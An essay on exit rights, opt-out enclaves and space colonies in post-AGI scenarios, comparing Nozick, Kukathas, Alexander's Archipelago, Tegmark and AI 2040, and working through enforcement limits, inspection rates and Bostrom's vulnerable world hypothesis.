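# Exit Rights, Opt-Out Communities and Breakaway Colonies in Post-AGI Scenarios: Whether Freedom to Leave Undermines Enforcement

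## What it means to leave, and what would still have to be enforced

An exit right is a protected freedom to leave a community or state and live under other rules. Hopeful accounts of the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, often include one. Dissenters may move to a seastead (a permanent settlement on the open sea), an enclave (a self-governing community on Earth with different rules from the society around it) or a settlement in space. Many of these accounts also depend on a few rules that bind everyone, and on some authority that detects and stops breaches. Exit rights can conflict with enforcement, since people who travel far enough may be beyond that authority's reach.

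In an invented case set in 2070, there has been no war for thirty years. Elected governments make nearly all the laws, but four minimum rules bind everyone. Nobody may keep slaves, torture anyone, or build a weapon that could kill millions, and nobody may build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, without permission. A central authority, part human and part AI, enforces only these rules. Five thousand people who dislike how much of daily life AI now runs ask to leave for a floating city in the South Pacific, and the authority lets them go. Twenty years later the community asks to move to Mars, and later still to a planet of another star. Should the authority answer these later requests differently, and if so, why?

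The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* ends in a similar place. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China might agree to slow AI down and delay ASI until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, describes the settlement that follows. AIs that people have good reason to trust take over the "sovereignty layer" of government, including the final say over nuclear weapons, while humans keep the "policy layer" of day-to-day decisions. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* points out that the scenario has rules against slavery and torture, and that it does not specify exit rights but could include them.

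A scenario here is a worked-out account of how the future could go. It need not be a forecast. The AI Futures Project calls its own scenario a recommendation, and *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios that policymakers can use to test their plans. A scenario is stable if its minimum rules continue to hold even though some people would gain by breaking them and some will try. Governments, borders and customs can all change in a stable world. Defection means breaking the minimum rules, or gaining from other people's compliance without complying oneself. Leaving is not in itself defection, since the 5,000 could keep all four rules on Mars. People who stay can also defect, as a family would if it broke one of the rules in its basement.

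### A way of life, a jurisdiction and the minimum rules

People who leave a community's way of life give up its customs, faith or daily routine, but may stay in the same country. The usual worry is that someone who wants to leave will be unable to, since a community can make leaving impossible without physically confining anyone. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a work on self-governing communities, holds that members cannot sign away their basic education or their access to knowledge of other communities, because someone who knows of no alternative has no real right to exit. It also raises the question of whether members can give up the material resources they would need to start again elsewhere. It puts the right to exit first when that right conflicts with a community's integrity.

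Leaving a state's jurisdiction means leaving its courts, taxes, schools and licences. The 5,000 do this when their floating city sets up its own government. But jurisdictions can overlap, and some require very little. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) picture a far future in which some planets govern themselves with little outside input, within a hierarchy of federations where the wider federations require less of their members. At the widest level, large regions of space share only the ground rules they need for peaceful relations. A planet could leave almost every government and still be bound by those ground rules.

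Leaving the minimum rules is different from moving away or changing governments, and the nearest existing parallel is withdrawal from an arms treaty. When North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, its people stayed where they were, under the same government, and the state tried to leave only the rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, although the treaty has a withdrawal clause, which requires a departing state to disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision. Where a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that there is no right to withdraw, unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies one. Finke nevertheless favours a way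 out of any agreement to limit AI, because states whose view of the risks may change quickly will hesitate to join without one, and a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. These are serious reasons to include an exit clause even in the most important rules, but they are separate from the reasons for letting people move to Mars.

Most disputes about exit conflate these things. In an early example from a 2001 mailing list, Jim Fehlinger asked whether a person, two friends, or everybody at once could leave for a universe of their own without the "Sysop", a hypothetical superintelligence that protects everyone and mediates between them. This was also a question about enforcement, because the Sysop is what prevents torture, and Yudkowsky (2001) answered it that way in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*. He allowed a Sysop-free departure if the alternative was total extinction, and added that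 torture and child abuse might then return.

The argument in the comments on the *AI 2040* announcement follows the same pattern. One commenter is unconvinced that large parts of the universe should go to religious fundamentalists, which is an objection to a way of life. The reply cites the rules against slavery and torture and suggests enforcing exit rights as well, which would make the freedom to leave a community one of the minimum rules. A believer's daughter on a distant planet can leave her parents' faith only if somebody will stop the elders from holding her, so weaker enforcement would make it harder for her to leave.

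### The four parts of enforcement

Upholding a rule requires detecting a breach, attributing it to the right people, getting to where they are, and stopping or punishing them. Writing on AI treaties concentrates on detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys tools that give one party confidence that another is following the rules, but does not cover responses to violations. Detection does little against a party that breaks the rules openly. For that case, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on separate enforcement, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

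Even detection involves several tasks, each of which can fail separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers treaties that limit AI by controlling specialised chips. Inspectors would have to keep monitored sites from breaking the agreement, steer new chips into monitored sites, and find undeclared chips. As the hardware needed for a violation shrinks, finding undeclared chips becomes impractical first, because a small site looks like any other building and there are many more buildings to search. The paper assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal and sovereignty obstacles, which a self-governing city would add.

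Detection does not have to be perfect if the harm is slow to arrive. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example. Inspectors in the scenario track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and the scenario's authors calculate that a secret project running on the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan therefore tries to finish its work before that time is up. The same reasoning yields a rough test for any breach whose harm is irreversible:

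time to detect + time to attribute + time to reach + time to stop < time from the start of the breach to the harm

Suppose a forbidden weapon takes two years to build, its makers leave the first detectable signs after eighteen months, and investigators need another month to identify them. If the makers live in the floating city, a ship can arrive within a week, more than four months before the weapon is finished. If they live on Mars, the crossing takes nine months, so the ship arrives four months after the weapon is finished. If they live around another star, they will finish before anyone at home knows they began, because a radio signal from even the nearest one takes over four years to arrive.

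Distance hardly matters for the floating city, then, but it is harder to establish who there is responsible for a crime. If a new virus appeared in three ports and was traced to the city's laboratories, the culprit could be the city's government, a dozen residents, or a visitor who chose the place because no state records who comes and goes. Punishing all 5,000 people for one visitor's crime would give every other community a reason to doubt that obedience will protect it, but an authority that waits for certainty may act too late. Small-scale work indoors is also harder to detect once a community has sent outside inspectors home.

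The weak point in enforcing rules on Mars is getting there. The authority may know exactly what is happening and who is responsible, and still have nobody on site to act.

Interstellar distance weakens all four parts, punishment most of all. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the extreme case of an aggressor who conquers a settled galaxy. Neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of the conquest and prepare a response, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave retaliation to the others. Deterrence also weakens, since few people will fear a penalty that falls on their remote descendants. Under the test above, the only solution is to cut the travel time to zero by stationing an enforcer at the destination beforehand, as Forethought proposes.

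### How leaving can turn into defection

This would matter little if everyone who left kept their word. Some might not, for three main reasons that apply to different people.

Hostile groups can use exit as cover. Perhaps thirty of the 5,000 want a laboratory that no inspector visits, while the rest only want to live with less AI. Anyone with something to hide has an extra motive to leave. How much that matters depends on what thirty people can do. They would be enough to do great harm in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, where some reachable technology almost certainly brings devastation unless governance becomes much stronger. But a group that applies to leave draws attention to itself, and thirty conspirators may well be harder to find in a city of twenty million than in a floating town where everyone knows the neighbours.

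Peaceful groups may defect because they benefit from it. Suppose the central authority runs a worldwide watch for new diseases and charges every community a share of the cost. The floating city stops paying but is still protected. In a world of ten billion people the loss is trivial, about one part in two million, so any other community of that size could make the same calculation. Governments now solve this problem by taxing people whether or not they agree, and Forethought doubts that anyone could fund shared goods so easily among distant colonies that answer to no authority. Refusing to pay is not defection when a community gets no benefit, as when settlers on Mars decline to fund a flood barrier in Rotterdam.

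A small group can do more damage by opting out of a shared restriction, such as a limit on ASI, than by opting out of a tax. A community that ignores the limit may overtake those that respect it. Finke thinks one likely reason for abandoning an AI treaty would be that a state outside it had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members have. A single group that opts out can therefore give everyone else a reason to leave too.

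The third danger is that a colony's culture will drift over generations. The founders of the Mars colony may mean their promise, but their great-grandchildren will not have made it. Forethought argues that across billions of galaxies, with cultures slowly diverging from their parent civilisations, some settlement will eventually go badly wrong even if the chance for any one of them is very low. A background check at departure might catch the thirty conspirators, but it can't screen people born a century later.

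Whether settlers' beliefs would drift is uncertain. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same dogma for more than a few thousand years, and thinks it probably wouldn't last more than a few hundred. Another asks what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful, and expects others to copy the practice once somebody tries it. That would be a form of lock-in, in which an institution or a set of values is fixed indefinitely. An AI able to hold a colony to its founders' religion could presumably also hold it to their promise to obey the minimum rules, but that would bind descendants who had no say in the religion or the promise.

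### Why writers of scenarios include exit

A world made safe by universal oversight tends to read like a threat, which gives an author reason to include exit despite these difficulties. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve. In "1984", a human surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. "Libertarian Utopia" is at the other end of the range. In it, humans, machines and mixtures of the two live in peace thanks to property rights, which somebody would still have to uphold.

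Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, suggests that utopias make a bad impression because any detailed picture of a good society shows particular ways of living that most readers would not choose. A world where everyone lives that way feels "totalitarian" even if the author did not intend it. He tested a number of utopias on several hundred people, and none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. Although the respondents leaned heavily to the political left, they rated a world of personal freedom highest and one centred on government very low. The survey measures which short descriptions people like, not which societies would last. But it does suggest why authors emphasise choice, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did with a framework of communities that anyone may leave. The highest-rated description lets people do whatever they want only if they are not interfering with someone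 else's life, and that condition would still have to be enforced.

Karnofsky's own utopia, in *Visualizing Utopia*, also needs an enforcer. He imagines a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a different kind of world, and anyone can design more. Residents may choose to forget that the waiting room exists, on condition that they return to it after ten years and can choose again. Somebody has to bring them back, and must be able to intervene in every world to do so.

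The freedom to leave answers the charge that a safe world would be uniform or oppressive, but it does not remove the need for an authority. Liberal and security-minded writers disagree about how strong that authority must be. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI to a single dominant institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, and they value elections, separated powers and individual rights partly as barriers against such an institution. Forethought would let colonists govern themselves in nearly everything, but would probably drop its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the enforcer would keep to its narrow code. It remains unclear whether an authority strong enough to hold 5,000 people on Mars to four rules could be trusted to leave the rest of their lives alone, and whether a world without such an authority could safely let them leave.

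## Political designs that guarantee exit, and the authority they keep

Political designs that guarantee exit differ widely in the tasks they give the central authority. Their designers tend to be much vaguer about who controls and pays for that authority than about the communities themselves.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known design takes up the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Scholars have mostly written about the earlier parts, as the blog A Thousand Nations pointed out in *Robert Nozick’s Framework For Utopia* (2009). In those parts, according to *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick argues that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which only protects rights to life, liberty, property and contract. In the last part, he tries to show that such a state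 could also be inspiring.

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world and live in it, with whatever inhabitants you choose, but each of them can do the same. If you imagine a world where you are emperor and everyone else serves you, your servants will imagine the same world without you and leave. You would have to keep improving the terms until somebody wanted to stay. Nozick calls a world an association if everyone is free to leave it, and an "east-berlin" if some inhabitants are not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting association they would rather join.

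Nozick compares associations that people are free to leave to firms in a competitive labour market. A firm that pays a worker less than she adds to its income will lose her to a rival, and an association that gives a member less than she contributes will lose her too. But members have no reason to admit somebody who would take more from them than he contributes. The freedom to leave therefore protects people whom other communities want much more than it protects people whom no community would take.

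Real people can't create worlds, so the nearest equivalent is a large number of communities that people can join if the members accept them, and leave when they like. Nozick's main reason for favoring this is that people differ too much for any single community to be best for all of them. He also argues that nobody knows enough to design the best community in advance, even for one kind of person, so it makes more sense to let people try many and abandon the failures. The framework excludes only utopians who would force everyone into their pattern, so the communities themselves need not be libertarian. A commune can abolish private property and a religious settlement can ban alcohol, provided that the members are there willingly.

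Nozick knew that real communities, unlike imaginary ones, would pollute and threaten each other, that moving would be expensive, and that some communities would keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore has a central authority stop communities from invading others or seizing their property, and settle disputes that they cannot settle peacefully. Someone must also protect the freedom to leave. But he declines to discuss how to control an authority powerful enough to do all this, because he has nothing to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. That omission was reasonable for a philosopher in 1974, but it is a serious gap for anyone who applies the framework to a world with ASI, since the usual checks depend partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order.

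His account of who pays comes from earlier in the book, where the state grows out of private firms that sell protection. The dominant firm forbids outsiders to enforce their own rights by methods that might endanger its customers. It owes the outsiders compensation for this, and the cheapest form is to protect them too, so paying customers cover part of the cost of protecting people who never signed up.

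Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* objects that any such framework would have to emerge among existing states, most of them hostile to it, and that arguments about ideal justice do little to create it. It advises supporters to look for zones and niches where they can build something. An enclave's freedom would then depend at first on its neighbours' tolerance, whatever rights its charter listed.

### Kukathas and the distrust of a strong centre

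The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants an even weaker centre. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. His basic principle is freedom of association, which implies that people may leave an association and that associations must tolerate each other, including those that treat their members in ways most liberals would condemn. He defends this by appeal to conscience, arguing that people care deeply about not having to live in a way they believe to be wrong, and that they disagree about what is wrong.

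Kukathas thinks of the state as an umpire that keeps the peace among the islands. In his view, it should not try to make them just, because people disagree about justice, and an authority strong enough to impose one answer would also impose its mistakes on everybody. When authority is dispersed, a bad ruler harms only one island. Such an umpire costs little, so Kukathas does not need an elaborate theory of how to fund it.

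His exit right is correspondingly limited. A woman is free to leave if nobody stops her, even if she would lose her home, her income and every friend she has. The state has no duty to make leaving easier. He did accept in a 1992 article that the freedom to leave means little without a wider society that is open to people who have left their groups, so at least one community has to admit outsiders.

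The argument from mistakes is strong and applies to every central authority in these scenarios, but it depends on the islands' mistakes staying local. Kukathas had religious minorities, immigrants and indigenous peoples in mind, and the worst things such groups do mostly hurt their own members. If an island could release a virus that kills millions, its mistakes would spread as widely as the umpire's. Someone who accepts everything Kukathas says about fallible rulers would then have to compare how likely a community and the centre each are to make such a mistake.

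### Alexander's Archipelago

Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives the fullest account of what the centre would do. Alexander starts with the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If only violence and theft count as harm, the rule permits tobacco advertising, even though it leads more people to smoke. If indirect harms like this count too, every group can claim that its opponents' way of life damages society, which revives the conflicts that liberalism was supposed to end.

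Alexander's solution is to let people with different views of harm live apart. In his thought experiment, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Each colony writes a charter and chooses its own form of government, such as direct democracy or absolute monarchy. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, and gives it a series of tasks.

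UniGov bans war, and every community contributes to a single army whose only job is to stop invasions. UniGov also restricts harms that cross borders. If some communities emit enough carbon to threaten others, it orders them to stop, backed by the army if they refuse. Each community decides how much contact it wants with the outside, and nobody may broadcast to it against its will or bring televisions into a settlement that has given up modern technology.

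UniGov reserves its harshest penalty for violations of the exit right. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and receive free transport to another community. If her neighbours try to stop her, or threaten her family, UniGov destroys their city. Because a child may not know that leaving is possible, UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community. All children take a class where they learn about the other communities and where to find the nearest UniGov representative. The capital, which UniGov runs itself, admits everyone, so even people whom no other community wants have somewhere to go, which Nozick's framework does not guarantee.

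UniGov collects taxes, and Alexander imagines that most people are glad to pay them out of loyalty to the institution that lets them live as they please. He also expects that some would cheat, such as parents who might move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children had grown up. UniGov would charge such people a higher rate in their new homes. The extra money might go to the community they left, or to UniGov instead, so that a woman who fled an oppressive community would not have to subsidise it.

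UniGov seems to do a lot, although Alexander says it does very little and compares it to the libertarians' minimal state. He gives it an army, an environmental regulator, control over broadcasts and imports, an office within reach of everyone, a teacher for every child and a tax system that follows people across borders. Most of these tasks exist so that people who are poor, young or frightened can actually leave. Kukathas avoids nearly all of them because he accepts an exit right that such people could seldom use.

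*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the sharpest criticism. It asks who would serve in the army and who would control it, who would choose the teachers and the curriculum, and why people would love paying taxes to a government in which they have no say. It also predicts that if anyone facing punishment can sail off and found a new island, few communities will be able to enforce their rules, and many will splinter into groups of one or two people. But requiring colonies to support themselves favours large communities, which people stay in because they need the goods.

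The replies mostly defend the purpose of the essay. One commenter says that no model transfers completely to the real world, and that a good one includes the features that matter for a decision. Another treats the Archipelago as a standard for judging whether a change, such as the secession of Texas or California, moves the world closer to it. The critic answers that conclusions drawn from a world with a wizard in it don't carry over to politics. Nobody in the exchange explains who controls the army. The splintering objection looks weaker, because Alexander gives ships only to groups that can sustain a colony, so a lone offender would have to find another community willing to admit him.

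Alexander had his own practical doubts. The real world has no large unsettled frontier. Americans can already move to Canada or another state, but hardly any do so for political reasons, because they have jobs, families and homes. Those who can leave easily tend to be refugees with nothing to lose or the very rich. If he is right, the threat to leave puts less pressure on bad governments than the theory assumes.

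An anonymous page on a text-comparison site contains what appears to be an earlier draft by Alexander, which traces the idea to an online game he ran in 2011. Groups of players applied for a homeland and named the level of technology they thought best for human flourishing. The world government then used superhuman powers to keep each homeland at exactly that level and protect it from the others. Alexander gave himself absolute power over the game, and the players elected a figurehead. The published essay drops the limit on technology. With the limit, UniGov would have had much less to inspect, because a government has little reason to search a homeland for engineered viruses if it knows the homeland cannot build anything beyond a steam engine.

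### Tegmark's zones and sectors

Two scenarios in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) put AI into designs of this kind. In one, a libertarian utopia where peace depends on property rights, the land is split into zones for machines, for humans or for both, and people may go anywhere the owner accepts them. Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last, since machines far more intelligent than people would have no obvious reason to keep respecting human property. An enforcer would have to restrain these machines, and only the machines themselves would be strong enough to do so.

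In his benevolent dictatorship, a single superintelligent AI enforces the rules. It divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as religion, art, knowledge and pleasure. Each sector has its own rules, but universal rules forbid residents to harm others, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence. Travel between sectors is quick, and people may move whenever they like. The AI provides for everyone, so nobody pays taxes to support it. Everyone wears a bracelet that lets the AI watch, punish, sedate or kill them.

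On paper this is a more generous exit right than Nozick's or Kukathas's, since people can move to any sector for free. But surveillance is total, and nobody can move out of the dictator's range. We can therefore infer very little about the centre's power over the communities from how easily people move between them.

### Dividing up space in *AI 2040*

Space would supply the frontier that Alexander said was missing. The AI Futures Project discusses space in an epilogue and in a supplement that *AI 2040* lists under speculative analysis. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team took this material out of the main text because it feared that discussing auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

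*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes the plan in order to dispute part of it. People receive claims to resources in space, which they can sell for assets on Earth. Universal rights apply to everyone, and a tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, and a staged release in which people would receive 10 percent of the resources immediately, another 10 percent after a century and another after a millennium. It also raises the concern that if people expect resources to be divided according to bargaining power, they will spend the years before ASI competing for position instead of reducing risk.

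A claim of this sort is an exit right with land attached, which none of the earlier designs offers to everyone. Someone who sells her galaxy may still leave Earth, but only for a place whose owner will admit her. *Contra* expects the rich to end up with most of the claims, as happened in Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts this, because each person would hold about one ten-billionth of everything within reach, and there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The scenario lends this view some support, since by 2035 its governments pay every citizen a dividend worth about $1.6 million a year, and few people would have to sell in order to eat. The dividend would also let ordinary people afford to move, though a government could easily discourage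 them from leaving by withholding it.

*Contra* proposes either forbidding all sales of claims, much as the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery, or leaving the more distant resources for later generations to allocate. A reader replied that people could win a larger share of later rounds by cloning themselves. The suggested remedy is to count all of a person's clones as one claimant. That might work, but a rule meant only to divide land fairly would then require a register of who was a copy of whom in every participating colony.

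People also disagree about whether such claims would mean anything. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to think that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies, because property rights are unlikely to survive the arrival of ASI. One reply accepts that they may not survive and that a misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything. It argues, however, that an AI that follows its developer's instructions in the way today's systems do might well keep existing property in place. The reply seems right that this is one possibility among several, and the epilogue's division of space applies only if it happens.

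In this design, the centre has to protect the claims and enforce the bans on slavery and torture. The supplement suggests that each probe might carry a nightwatchman, an ASI that stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others. It also says that an advanced ASI might need considerable thought to work out exactly what the bans cover. In the comments, one of the scenario's authors hopes that AIs will be philosophically competent enough to settle such questions, but concedes that making them so may be very difficult. Communities would therefore agree to a short list of rules before anyone knew what they required, and the same AIs might both interpret and enforce them.

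### How a narrow mandate grows

All these designs except the dictatorship rest on the hope that a centre with only a few tasks will leave people alone. Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* defends that hope by comparing UniGov, whose one task is protecting the right to leave, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA has had some success because it sticks to nuclear matters. If activists used it to promote women's rights in Iran, it would lose its credibility, and Iran would probably acquire nuclear weapons without becoming any more feminist. On this view, a central body should do fewer other things the more urgent its main problem is.

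This is good advice about purposes, but it doesn't settle how far the centre must reach into people's lives to achieve even one of them. That depends on the harm. The centre can deal with invasion and carbon emissions without entering anyone's home. An invasion is easy to see, so an army waiting at the border can respond to it. Emissions are harder to detect, but instruments outside a community can measure much of what it releases, and the damage builds up slowly enough to leave time for an argument and a warning.

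If a small group can prepare a weapon indoors, the central authority has to find it while it is still in the laboratory, because once the harm crosses a border it is too late to prevent it. From outside, that laboratory looks like many others that do legitimate work, such as making vaccines. If the authority searches only where it already has evidence, it will miss any group that leaves none. To catch those groups, it has to search people who have done nothing wrong.

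A simple calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose inspectors visit a share *p* of all laboratories each month, chosen at random, that a visit always uncovers forbidden work, and that the work takes *T* months. Then

chance of missing the forbidden laboratory = (1 − *p*)^*T*

If the work takes eighteen months, inspectors must visit about 23 percent of laboratories every month to have a 99 percent chance of finding it, which means visiting each laboratory nearly three times a year on average. If better tools cut the work to two months, they must visit 90 percent every month. Inspectors would also miss things, so the true figures are higher. If the equipment becomes small enough to fit in a spare room, inspectors would have to cover every home as well. Human inspectors could not do that, but sensors and AI might be able to.

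Nobody has to be greedy for power, and the centre keeps the same mandate throughout. At each step it is still only preventing harm to other communities.

The IAEA went through a mild version of this. For years its inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty whose declared sites they had been inspecting, had run a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement for states to sign. States that accept it must report on uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make centrifuge parts, and must give inspectors access to more places at short notice. The agency still looks only for nuclear weapons, in keeping with Unifixion, but it looks in many more places. Even these wider inspections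 can stay limited because a bomb needs rare materials and large plants, which a virus does not.

Nozick saw part of the difficulty. In an earlier chapter he argues that an authority may not forbid an act that would cause harm only if the person later decided to do wrong, though it may forbid the act if it is already a step in a plan to do wrong. By that standard, a community may study a dangerous virus to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The equipment may be identical, so inspectors would have to know what people intend. Nozick also allows the authority to prohibit merely risky activities if it compensates those who lose by the prohibition. Applied to inspections, this would mean paying innocent communities for the intrusion, which would at least give the centre a reason to inspect no more than necessary.

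Instead of watching everyone, governments can confine the dangerous technology to a few places and watch those. The governments in *AI 2040* fear that someone could turn the methods behind a cancer cure into a biological weapon, so they restrict AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor heavily. People elsewhere can live with much less scrutiny. Alexander's game confined technology by capping what each homeland could have. Confinement would suit the floating city's 5,000 residents, who left because they wanted less AI, but not a group that left to have more. Confinement also becomes harder to maintain as the hardware needed for a violation shrinks, and *Introducing Plan A* warns that stopping that trend entirely might take measures that look authoritarian.

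A centre could in principle inspect everything but enforce only the four minimum rules, much as airport staff search every passenger for weapons but ignore what the passengers read. But a body able to find a hidden laboratory in any home can also find a dissident or an unlicensed church, and then only its own restraint, or somebody else's power over it, keeps its mandate narrow. Unifixion gives a discouraging example from the United States. The Constitution limited the federal government to listed powers, but according to Unifixion, Franklin Roosevelt used the emergency of the Great Depression to exceed those limits. Many Americans approve of that expansion, but the written list did not prevent it.

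The designs offer different safeguards against this, and some offer none. Nozick refers the reader to the literature on checks and balances. Alexander relies on public affection for UniGov, and the AI Futures Project relies on AIs that have proved trustworthy over many years, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. Kukathas would say that it is only safe never to build such a body. He may be right about customs and religion, but his archipelago has no way to stop one community from secretly building weapons and using them against all the others.

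| Design | Who may leave | What the centre enforces | Who pays | Who controls the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Anyone, if another community will admit them | No invasion or seizure; settlement of disputes; freedom to leave | Customers for protection, who also help cover outsiders | Left to existing ideas about checks and balances |
| Kukathas's archipelago | Anyone, at their own expense | Peace among associations | Little to fund | Authority stays dispersed |
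| Alexander's Archipelago | Anyone, with free transport and a capital that admits all | No war or cross-border harm; limits on unwanted media; exit; child-rearing laws and a class on alternatives | Taxpayers in all communities, with extra charges for some who leave | Unspecified |
| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Anyone, if a property owner will admit them | Property rights | Left open | Unspecified |
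| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | Anyone, but only to another sector | Bans on harm, weapons and rival superintelligence, plus local rules | The AI | Nobody |
| *AI 2040* epilogue | Holders of claims in space, and others whom an owner admits | Property claims; bans on slavery and torture; possibly exit | Unsettled for distant colonies | Trusted AIs, in consultation with human governments |

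## How one group outside oversight could endanger everyone

Kukathas's archipelago can do without a strong central authority only if the harm from each community's mistakes stays within that community. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains how technology could let that harm spread. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A ball cannot be put back once drawn, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one so far through luck rather than wise policy.

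Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In the scenario he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, while police raid homes and may execute anyone who owns forbidden materials.

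### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. First, states cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to stop every small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states think their vital security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

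Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, catastrophe is not inevitable, since the world could leave the default condition in time. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. This gives people a reason to favour both, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it.

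He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they have very different implications for a community the size of the floating city.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Could one enclave of 5,000 cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, if a few members wanted to |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed | Only if it became a great power, perhaps by building an ASI |
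| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | A much worse version of global warming | No, because its share would be tiny |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Yes, but inspectors who shared its mistake would not stop it |

The case for watching small enclaves therefore rests mainly on Type 1. This kind of vulnerability depends on how easy a technology is to use and how much damage each use does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen in a year that would kill billions from a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

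Milder remedies work against only some black balls. Governments can restrict materials, unless the ingredients are already widely available. They can threaten punishment, but that does not deter people who are willing to die. Protecting against Type 1 in general would therefore require intercepting anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck that sends video and sound to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

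Bostrom considers it unacceptable for even one state to lack continuous surveillance or another almost perfectly reliable safeguard if a single malicious use of a biotechnology could start a pandemic that kills billions. A state that refused any such safeguard because it valued privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it governed itself well otherwise. The same would be true of the floating city. But this conclusion holds only if such a technology exists, and the city could use another safeguard instead of surveillance if it were equally reliable.

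### Adding up small chances

A community's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it causes a catastrophe, if it has not done so already. Suppose that each of *N* communities has the same hazard rate, *p* per year. The chance that one community gets through a year without causing a catastrophe is 1 − *p*. If the communities act independently, the chance that they all do is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that they all do so for *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^(*NT*). It follows that

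chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 communities over 100 years have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one catastrophe. For small *p*, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−*pNT*), so only the product of the three numbers matters. A thousand communities over a thousand years would be just as dangerous.

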